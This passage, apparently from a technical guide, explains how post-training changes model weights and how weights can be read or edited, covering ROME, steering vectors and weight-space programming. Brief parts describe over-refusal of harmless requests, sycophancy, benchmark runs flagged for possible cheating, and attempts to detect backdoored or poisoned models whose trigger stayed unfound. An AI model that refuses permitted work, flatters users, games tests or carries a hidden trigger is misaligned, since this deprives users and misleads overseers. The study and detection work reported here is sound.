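| Swap | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into the base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
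| Base tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers | 29 (5%) | 26% | About 8% |
| DAPO tokens into the base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| Base tokens into the DAPO model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | About 8% |

So two models can agree on almost every token and still differ threefold in accuracy. Most of the base model's replacement tokens looked reasonable but led to wrong solutions. The 38 words don't contain everything the model learned from SimpleRL, because the RL-trained model chose each of those tokens after processing the whole problem and everything written so far, and the program had to run both models at every position to find where to swap.

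### Counting the weights that changed

RL seems to change few weights, just as it changes few token choices. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models from before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 68.5 to 96 percent of weights were unchanged after RL or preference training, compared with 6 to 15 percent after SFT. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86 percent after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

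The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through the model's matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its final value in the original run, and the new models did at least as well on the tests as the originals.

They attributed the pattern mainly to the training data, not to RL itself. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model left about 91 percent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. Some of these comparisons used models that other groups had released, so the training may have differed in other ways too.

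Zhu and colleagues found a flaw in the measure. The bf16 format stores small numbers more finely than large ones, so a fixed tolerance doesn't suit weights of every size. A weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. In Mukherjee and colleagues' own figures, reducing the tolerance to 0.00000001 lowered the unchanged share from 96 to 72 percent in one model and from 81 to 52 percent in another.

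Zhu and colleagues instead checked whether each weight's stored bf16 value was exactly the same. They still found a large gap, with 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. The lower RL figures also reflect the choice of models, since every result below 60 percent came from versions of the same 1.5-billion-weight model. But when they raised the learning rate for RL, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which suggested that many weights had been receiving updates too small to change their stored values.

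In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO and examined individual training steps. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, so the algorithm calculated a change for nearly all of them. But after rounding to bf16, about 99 percent of the weights had the same value as before the step.

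| Study | Comparison | Unchanged after RL or preference training | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whole run, tolerance of 0.00001 | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole run, same bf16 value | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One step, same bf16 value | About 99% | Not measured |

### How rounding hides small changes

Between each power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart, at 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. A weight of exactly 0.02 is stored as 0.02002. It has to rise by about 0.00008, past the midpoint between 0.02002 and 0.02014 at 0.02008, before the stored value changes.

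With Adam, a step at a typical RL learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003. The weight of 0.02 would need 27 such steps in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.00005, which can suit SFT, two steps would be enough.

As a rule of thumb, a change must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to register. A step of 0.000003 is therefore likely to show up immediately only in weights smaller than about 0.0008. In the models Miahi and Belilovsky measured, 95 to 98 percent of weights were larger than that.

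The hidden changes aren't necessarily lost, because most training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these changes add up. That is why many more weights have changed by the end of a run than after one step.

The number format also affects the best learning rate. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) varied how many of a model's layers they trained. Their rule is that training 16 layers instead of one calls for about a sixteenth of the learning rate with a 32-bit copy of the weights, and about a quarter without it. Lowering the rate has a stronger effect in bf16 without the copy, because it makes every step smaller and also causes more steps to be lost to rounding.

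Experiments with higher precision confirm how much rounding matters. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that the sparsity disappeared when they ran RL entirely in 32-bit numbers. Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that 77 to 98 percent of weights never changed in early fine-tuning runs that stored them in bf16, while at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same in later runs with 32-bit weights.

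So RL usually moves nearly all the weights, but many move too little to change their bf16 values. A model running in bf16 uses only those values, so it is unaffected by these small movements. RL systems often train on some machines and sample answers on others, which need the latest weights. Miahi and Belilovsky saved bandwidth by sending only the bf16 values that had changed. This reduced each transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines still had exactly the right weights.

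### Why the rank of an update can mislead

Researchers also describe an update by its *rank*, the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it. LoRA keeps this number low by design. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL and preference updates had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, even though most weights looked unchanged.

These two findings are compatible. If training changed only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about 99.98 percent of the weights would stay the same, but the update would have full rank because no row of it could be built from the others. A rank-1 update can change every weight.

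Rank counts even the weakest pieces of an update, and even random noise has full rank, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean the change is broad or complicated. Suppose singular value decomposition splits an update into four pieces with sizes 10, 1, 1 and 1. Its rank is 4, even though the first piece accounts for 97 percent of the sum of the squared sizes. The *stable rank* is that sum divided by the square of the largest size. Here it is 103/100, or 1.03, compared with 4 for four equal pieces.

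Altaf measured updates in both ways and compared them with random matrices of the same shape. In the main test, Altaf fine-tuned a 500-million-weight Qwen model on instructions, Wikipedia, Python code and scrambled Wikipedia text, using about the same number of tokens for each. Altaf also ran DPO twice, once with real preferences and once after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The table shows each measure as a share of the maximum.

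| Update | Pieces at least 1% as large as the largest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% |
| Wikipedia with the words scrambled | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| DPO, real preferences | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| DPO, half the preferences swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Random matrix | 99.6% | 43.6% |

The updates have a far lower stable rank than noise because each has a few strong directions and many weak ones, although they look almost like noise by the simple count. Thirteen pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

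Neither measure shows what a model learned. SFT on instructions looked much like training on Wikipedia. The two DPO updates also had nearly the same shape, but the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer in 65 percent of new pairs, while the other did so in 51 percent, about the same as guessing. A model can learn little from scrambled text beyond which words are common, yet training on it produced the most concentrated update of all, and Altaf couldn't explain why.

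The measures can't even show whether one model was fine-tuned from another. The obvious base model for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 SFT model was in fact unrelated to it, yet the difference between their weights had a stable rank of 7.7 percent, close to the 8.0 percent for the update from the real base model. Comparing the two sets of weights directly revealed the mismatch, because they had no correlation.

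Altaf also re-examined an argument that post-training is superficial. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training barely changes the *effective rank* of a model's full weight matrices. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix is spread over its directions. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. The effective rank changed by only 0.5 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

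The real update changed the effective rank even less, by 0.13 percent, and produced an assistant that scored 64.5 percent. Altaf tried the noise on only one small model and one maths test, but that is enough to show that an update can ruin a model even when the effective rank barely changes.

### What a count of changed weights says about behaviour

A developer can use a count of changed weights to work out how much data to send between machines, or to check whether rounding has erased the training. If no stored value has changed, the model will behave as before. Otherwise, the count is a poor guide to behaviour. Changing one of the toy model's six output weights made "unclear" as likely as "brilliant", while changing every weight could have little effect if the changes cancelled out.

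The result also depends on whether one counts the numbers trained or the weights changed. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained can change nearly every weight in the model, at least before rounding.

The same change in behaviour can give different counts of changed weights. Suppose part of a model computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the next matrix turns them into $w_1 a + w_2 b$. A programmer could rewrite the first part to produce $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, and replace the next two weights with $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The output would be the same for every prompt. If training raised $w_1$ by 0.1 in the original version, one weight would change, but the same change in output would require changing both weights in the rewritten version, by about 0.07 each.

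Zhu and colleagues rearranged two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in this way before training it with RL. Separate RL runs from the same model normally change many of the same weights. In the rearranged layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level, while it stayed high in the other layers. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the structure left by pretraining determines where RL makes its visible changes. Rounding could account for part of the result, because the rearrangement also changes which weights are small enough for a tiny step to register. Under either explanation, the positions of the changed weights depend on how the model stores its calculations, and two models that started with identical behaviour may share no more of these positions than expected by chance.

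## Reading and editing the weights directly

Counting the changed weights reveals little about behaviour. A developer could instead try to work out what they do, or change them by hand, and researchers now have partial methods for both. In November 2026, a group at MIT reported that one language model had repaired another by editing its weights, without training it.

### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

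In source code, the line `price = 45` has one job, and a programmer chose the name to explain it. A weight only sets how strongly one number counts towards another. What those two numbers stand for depends on the rest of the model, and there are no names or comments to explain them. The position of a weight has no fixed meaning either, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves every output the same. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tests of how well language models read and edit other networks, uses this in its design. It reorders and rotates the test networks so that a model can't succeed by remembering where something was in a published one.

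A model also packs many concepts into the same numbers, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, but the model has to keep track of three things about a text: whether it is French, whether it is about law and whether it is a poem. It can give each concept a direction, such as (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for poetry, and add up the directions that apply. To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the vector by that concept's direction, adds the results and sets any negative answer to zero:

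| Text | Vector | French | Law | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A French recipe | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An English contract | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A French contract | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A French poem about the law | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An English contract, with the second number set to zero | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scheme fails when all three concepts apply, which matters little if French poems about the law are rare. But neither number represents just one concept. If a developer noticed that the second number was high in legal texts and set it to zero, the model could no longer tell law from poetry. Any weight that feeds into the second number also affects both law and poetry.

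Longer vectors have room for many more concepts. In a vector of 7,168 numbers, the length used in Kimi K3, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1 percent, so the vector can represent far more concepts than it has numbers. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this effect, called superposition, in small trained networks in 2022. In a large model, a concept's direction typically involves thousands of numbers, and each of those numbers contributes to many other concepts.

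### Reading a trained model

Most researchers therefore look for directions instead of studying individual weights. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any one token. They inferred what a feature stood for from the texts that activated it. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the next token.

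When Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A reader can follow this chain almost as easily as an ELIZA rule, but it explains only one prompt. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. A person could need several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. The second network also only approximates the original. In an 18-layer test model, the version with replaced layers chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

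In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make weights easier to read by training small transformers while forcing roughly 999 in every 1,000 weights to be zero. They searched for the smallest part of a model that could do a simple Python task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For that task, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention step used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

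Across a set of such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Each circuit could do its task by itself with a low loss, but the tasks cover a tiny share of what even a small model does. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules the method out for large commercial models.

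The changes made by fine-tuning are easier to read, because the developer can subtract the base model. Researchers have run models from before and after narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text and averaged the difference between their internal vectors over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to a model's vectors as it wrote, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights that had learned, for example, false facts or a secret word. An AI agent given these results did more than twice as well at identifying the training's general aim as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

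These traces may be a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them, so they are probably better evidence about narrow fine-tuning, like the school tool's, than about a company's full post-training. They can be used to identify the subject of the training, but not to predict how the model will answer a particular prompt.

The most complete reading of 2026 was of a much simpler network, which plays a small version of the video game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave the network's 20,486 weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models had the game's rules and could analyse the weights with code, but they couldn't run the network. Claude took about six minutes and GPT-6 Astra about four, and both programs chose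 the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

This explains 100 percent of the tested behaviour, but Astra wrote the network itself instead of training it. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and many are in the hundreds, so the units work like on-off switches. In a comparable network trained with reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and half of them are smaller than 0.08.

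### Editing one fact at a time

Before 2026, the best-known way to edit weights without ordinary training was ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Suppose someone wants an older model, GPT-2 XL, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method has four steps:

1. Find where the model retrieves the fact. The program adds noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes much less probable. It then restores the original vector at one position and layer at a time. The answer typically recovers well when the program restores the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name.
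2. Compute a *key*. The last matrix in a feed-forward layer, $W$, turns a vector $k$ into an output $Wk$. The program averages the $k$ that appears at the end of "Eiffel Tower" after various opening words.
3. Find a new *value*, $v$. Gradient descent adjusts the layer's output vector, with the weights frozen, until the model answers "Rome".
4. Change $W$ so that this key produces this value:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

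The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to limit the change's effect on them. In the earlier toy example, changing the row for "unclear" in the direction (−1, 2) raised its logit after "Your essay is" without affecting "Your report is". If these were the only two prompts, the formula would change the row in that same direction, adding (−0.33, 0.67) to raise the logit by 1. In a real model, the formula can reduce side effects but can't prevent them all.

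Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which calculates the weight changes for many facts together and spreads them over several middle layers. They used it to insert 10,000 facts. Neither method fine-tunes the weights, but both use gradients to find the target vectors, as *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points out.

Early tests mostly covered the edited fact itself, close paraphrases and unrelated facts. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues also tested the consequences of an edit, such as whether a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also places it in Italy. The edited models often got these questions wrong, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. That year Peter Hase and colleagues also found that the tracing in the first step is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

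Repeated edits cause more damage. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit one fact after another. Earlier edits gradually stopped working, and then the models suddenly lost much of their general ability. Wanli Yang and colleagues found that even a single ROME edit could occasionally ruin a model.

Ordinary training also handles a long sequence of updates poorly. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim added 10,000 facts to a small language model in successive batches. With fine-tuning and LoRA, the model retained at most 36.3 percent of them, and its perplexity (e to the power of its average loss per word) rose from about 46 to above 1,000.

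Kim's own method stores each fact as a record outside the model's weights, which stay unchanged. If the record's subject appears in the last 64 tokens and the model's current vector closely matches one stored in the record, the program raises the logit of the stored answer above all others. With this method, the model answered 99.9 percent of the edited questions and 97.4 percent of their paraphrases, and 98.2 percent of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Anyone can read, correct or delete a record, so the method is more like the shop's price database than like fine-tuning.

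### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* changes what the model computes while it runs. To build one, a researcher averages the model's internal vectors on texts that show a trait, then subtracts the average for texts that don't. The program running the model then adds a multiple of the difference to the model's internal vectors at each token.

In the first toy model, the rows of weights were (0, 1) for "brilliant", (1, 0) for "unclear" and (2, −1) for "long". With the final vector (1, 2), "brilliant" had a probability of 0.665. Adding the steering vector (0, −1) gives (1, 1) and makes all three words equally likely, the same shift that an instruction to be frank produced earlier. Adding it twice gives (1, 0), which makes "brilliant" the least likely word but raises "long", rather than "unclear", to 0.665.

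Large models also go wrong when researchers steer them too hard. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compared steering with LoRA and direct changes to a matrix by writing all three in one formula:

$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Here $b$ is a *bias*, a vector that the layer adds regardless of its input, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of each change. Steering changes only $b$, so it adds the same vector at every token, while LoRA's effect depends on the input $h$. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the model's preference for the target concept rose with strength and then levelled off under all three methods. Its ability to write a coherent and relevant answer was highest near zero strength and fell as strength moved further from zero in either direction.

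Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its stored weights. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, researchers find this direction by fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. For the school tool, one copy could train on frank comments and the other on flattering ones. The subtraction would cancel much of what both copies learned, such as the length and layout of a comment. The researchers used this method to change traits such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that it often generalises further than steering the internal vectors.

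### The weight-space programming experiments

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write the weights of other networks without gradient descent. The paper called this *weight-space programming* and described it as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". The lead author's post about it on X had nearly 10 million views by mid-November.

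The experiments varied widely in the size of the network and in what Astra could use. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, both sorted them:

| Task | Size of the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 weights | The weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
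| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | Correct for all 3 models |
| Repair a driving network that got stuck | 172,000 | The weights as text and one recorded failure | Success rate rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three video games | 20,000 | A description of the game, no tools | Beat a trained network in one game |
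| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 runs | Won 70–79% of games against a trained network of the same size |
| Spot which of two models is sycophantic | 270 million | Python, without running the models | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 0.8 billion | Python and 50 runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at maths | 270 million | Python and 50 runs | Score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

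Each run could cover a large batch of problems or games. Honnibal points out that Astra read the raw numbers without tools only in networks of up to 172,000 weights. It used Python in every experiment on a language model, so its success with the small networks doesn't show that it could read Qwen's weights without tools.

### How Astra stopped Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons before it answers, and it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, 93 percent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it, according to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to reconstruct what Astra did:

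1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went round in circles.
2. It ran the texts through Qwen, averaged the internal vectors for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is the loop direction, $u$.
3. It edited the last feed-forward matrix in layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of such a matrix is a vector that the layer adds to its output in varying amounts. Astra replaced it with $w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$.
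4. It tried different columns and values of $\alpha$ on practice problems.

If $u$ is (1, 0) and a column is (0.2, 0.5), setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives (0, 0.5), which no longer pushes the model towards looping. Setting $\alpha$ to 6 gives (−1, 0.5), which pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as the original column pushed it towards looping. On the practice problems, editing every column with $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 percent, while using a random direction instead of $u$ gave 12.5 percent. Editing only 64 columns in each layer with $\alpha = 6$ gave 55 percent. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so this smaller edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model.

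The edited model scored 48.1 percent on MATH-500, and only 33 percent of its answers ran out of tokens. Its score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 21.0 to 62.3 percent. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the work involved 80 Python runs and took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to recover.

### An obstacle removed, but no new ability

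Maier accepts the result, which others have reproduced from the released files, but points out that the edit removed an obstacle, looping, and added no mathematical ability. Takehi and colleagues agree. Gemma 3 rarely loops, so Astra had little looping to remove there and could barely improve its score.

Turning off Qwen's long reasoning removes much of the same obstacle. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that the unedited model scores 41.0 percent on MATH-500 with long reasoning off. In Syed's own run, the model with Astra's edit scored 52.1 percent with reasoning on. The edit therefore gained about 11 points over turning reasoning off, compared with the headline gain of 40 points.

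On long documents, the small vision-language model in *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) often loops or produces the wrong output format, which an edit might fix. The model has also learned very little Arabic, and no direction in the weights can supply the missing words.

Editing weights can still make a model do a task without examples in the prompt. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models write the effect of a prompt's examples into the weights of weaker models. On six tasks, the edited models were about as accurate without the examples as they were with the examples or after fine-tuning. They did worse when the wording changed. The weaker models could already do these tasks with examples in the prompt, so here too the edits made an existing ability easier to use.

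The effect of Astra's edit is also hard to predict from the number of runs Astra had. Maier notes that the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1 percent with 25 runs instead of 50, and that Takehi and colleagues tried each run count only once.

### Simpler methods that do the same job

Barry noticed that Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing which columns to change and by how much. That choice is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If $v_j$ is the amount of $u$ to add to column $j$, and $h_t$ is the vector that enters the matrix at token $t$, the problem is

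$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{with} \quad v \cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{on looping tokens}, \quad |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{on productive ones}$$

The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push elsewhere. Minimising the sum sets most of the $v_j$ to zero. No solution meets every condition exactly, so Barry's program penalises violations instead. Each solution took about a minute:

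| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with a direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The last version used a simple repetition detector and no language model, although it kept Astra's choice of layers. Astra's invented texts gave a slightly better direction than Qwen's real answers, and Wang and colleagues also found that the invented texts worked substantially better. They classify the edit as a form of activation steering because it pushes the activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the current text.

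Ordinary gradient descent can find a much smaller fix. Syed trained only the 140 weights with the largest gradients, using correct answers that Qwen had written with its long reasoning off. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this raised the score from 15.4 to 39.0 percent. A version that trained 1,398 weights needed only fifty examples and two minutes.

Many of the chosen weights multiplied numbers that hardly varied from token to token. If such a number is always close to 2, raising its weight by 0.01 adds about 0.02 at every token, much as a steering vector would. Qwen's layers have no biases, so changing these weights is an easy way for training to create one. Syed tested this on a version of the model in which only these weights had been changed. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave about the same accuracy.

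Astra's edit still had an advantage when answers could be very long. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it scored 52.1 percent, while Syed's edits scored at most 46.7 percent. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 6.7 percent, while Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5 percent. Combining Astra's edit with a larger edit of Syed's at half strength gave the highest score, 62.2 percent. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improved the model's reasoning and the larger edit helped it stop.

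Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have tried the same steering recipe on Qwen. Barry and Wang's results support this, but Goedecke is wrong that the loops began after 32,000 tokens, which is where the test cut off the answers.

### What the game networks made easy

Goedecke also shows how little of a game network Astra needed to understand. The network's input is a 10 by 10 board, with a separate labelled grid for each kind of object, such as "agent" or "moving objects". The first layer has 16,000 of the network's roughly 17,000 weights, and three lines of Python turn them into a heatmap of the parts of the board the network responds to. In Breakout, the weights for the "agent" grid lie along the bottom row, where the paddle is.

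Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra was getting information from the weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in all 12 trials but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. On three new games, Astra worked out where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action did what. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test, describing this kind of reading as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations rather than tracing how the weights work together.

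Writing a network's weights directly is more impressive, but it works well only on some tasks. Astra's Breakout network scored 517 points, while the one Takehi and colleagues trained scored 25. Their network was probably a weak baseline, since another group reported a score of 679 after careful training, though possibly under different conditions. In the other two games, the trained networks scored higher than Astra's.

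When Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout test, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, so it wasn't copying a network it had seen. Older models could write a good playing strategy in Python but couldn't turn it into weights, so the new ability is a kind of compiling. Every model's Python programs still outscored its networks.

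Recognising handwritten digits has no such simple program. Astra's networks got about 50 percent right, compared with 82 percent for a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit, and 97 percent for a trained network. Feedback helps a lot. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) let Claude Fable 5.2 revise a different kind of network 50 times after seeing its mistakes, and the network reached about 90 percent. It used hand-designed detectors for strokes, corners and loops, which trained networks made largely unnecessary for this task decades ago.

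### How opaque the weights still are, and to whom

Researchers have long treated weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization" (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025, *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*). The weights are still opaque to a person who opens the file and scrolls through it.

A frontier model with analysis tools can read much more, at least in small networks. On WeightBench, where the maximum score is 1, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 for reading networks without running them and 0.86 for writing them. It scored 0.57 for repairs and skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. No agent's repair of a language model came close to a fix found with gradients.

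The benchmark also tests whether an agent can recognize when an edit is impossible. The agent has to distinguish an ability hidden by a fault from one the model never had, and refuse to edit in the second case. The Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. All these scores may be too low, because runs flagged for possible cheating counted as zero and nobody had yet reviewed them. Even so, a developer shouldn't trust a current model's claim, based on inspecting some weights, that it can add a missing skill.

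Finding hidden behaviour is harder still. Astra tried four times to identify the sycophantic model from weights alone and failed each time. When it could see attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked correctly in all three pairs, but guessing would do that one time in eight. A method designed to find a specific behaviour can get further. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* uses the weights alone to locate the layer most responsible for sycophancy, then reduces the sycophancy with an edit that needs no training.

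Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could detect deliberate tampering in small language models when given their weights as plain text. It found the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the tampering took place during the original training, and in 7 of 10 when it took place during later fine-tuning. It also identified a malicious set of added weights in 23 of 32 cases. But it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour or described what the model would do.

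The school tool's developer is in a better position than most because they have the training data and both sets of weights. Comparing the two models' internal vectors might reveal that the training concerned franker comments on essays. But it wouldn't show which other prompts now get different answers, whereas the pattern in an ELIZA rule shows which inputs the rule applies to. A teacher who uses the tool through a website doesn't have the weights and can judge the model only by what it writes.

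## Checking for unintended changes

The school tool's developer can't tell which answers have changed by reading the weights, so they have to run the model and check its answers. Unwanted changes often appear in answers unrelated to the training examples, so the tests have to cover much more than comments on essays.

### Tests to run before release

The developer should run every test on both the original and the fine-tuned model, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. A score of 70 percent on a maths test could be a gain or a loss, depending on what the original scored.

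| Test | Example for the school tool | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Essays kept out of training, with teachers who don't know which model wrote each comment | The model memorised its examples or learned the wrong lesson |
| Unrelated abilities | Maths, programming, general knowledge, following a format | Forgetting |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful | Too few refusals, or too many |
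| Open-ended questions | "I'm bored", or "What would you change about the world?" | A change in character that nobody thought to test for |

Each student's essays should all be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model may do well on the test because it was trained on a very similar essay.

Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as the question about killing a Python process, so the developer needs to test the model with both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

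Rare problems take many samples to find. If the model gives a disturbing answer 1 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 samples will contain one, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. With 300 samples, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions, and tracked nine categories of older abilities. Most of the damage was in tasks that required writing, such as code, a worked solution or a refusal. Multiple-choice scores held up fairly well, so a developer who used only multiple-choice tests could miss most of the loss.

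Running nine tests on every version takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry runs to pick three: general knowledge, maths and refusals of harmful prompts. On the other two tasks, those three tests led to the same choice of training settings as all nine.

### What a falling loss leaves out

The loss that a training program prints covers only the training examples. In the earlier toy run with a learning rate of 1, the loss on the essay example fell almost to zero, while the loss on the report example rose about tenfold. A developer watching only the first loss would have thought the run had succeeded. Loss on held-out essay comments is better evidence that the model has learned the task, but it doesn't cover other tasks either.

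Joshi and colleagues looked for a way to detect damage to a model's older abilities without testing them. They tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none of these differed noticeably between the runs that badly damaged older abilities and the runs that didn't.

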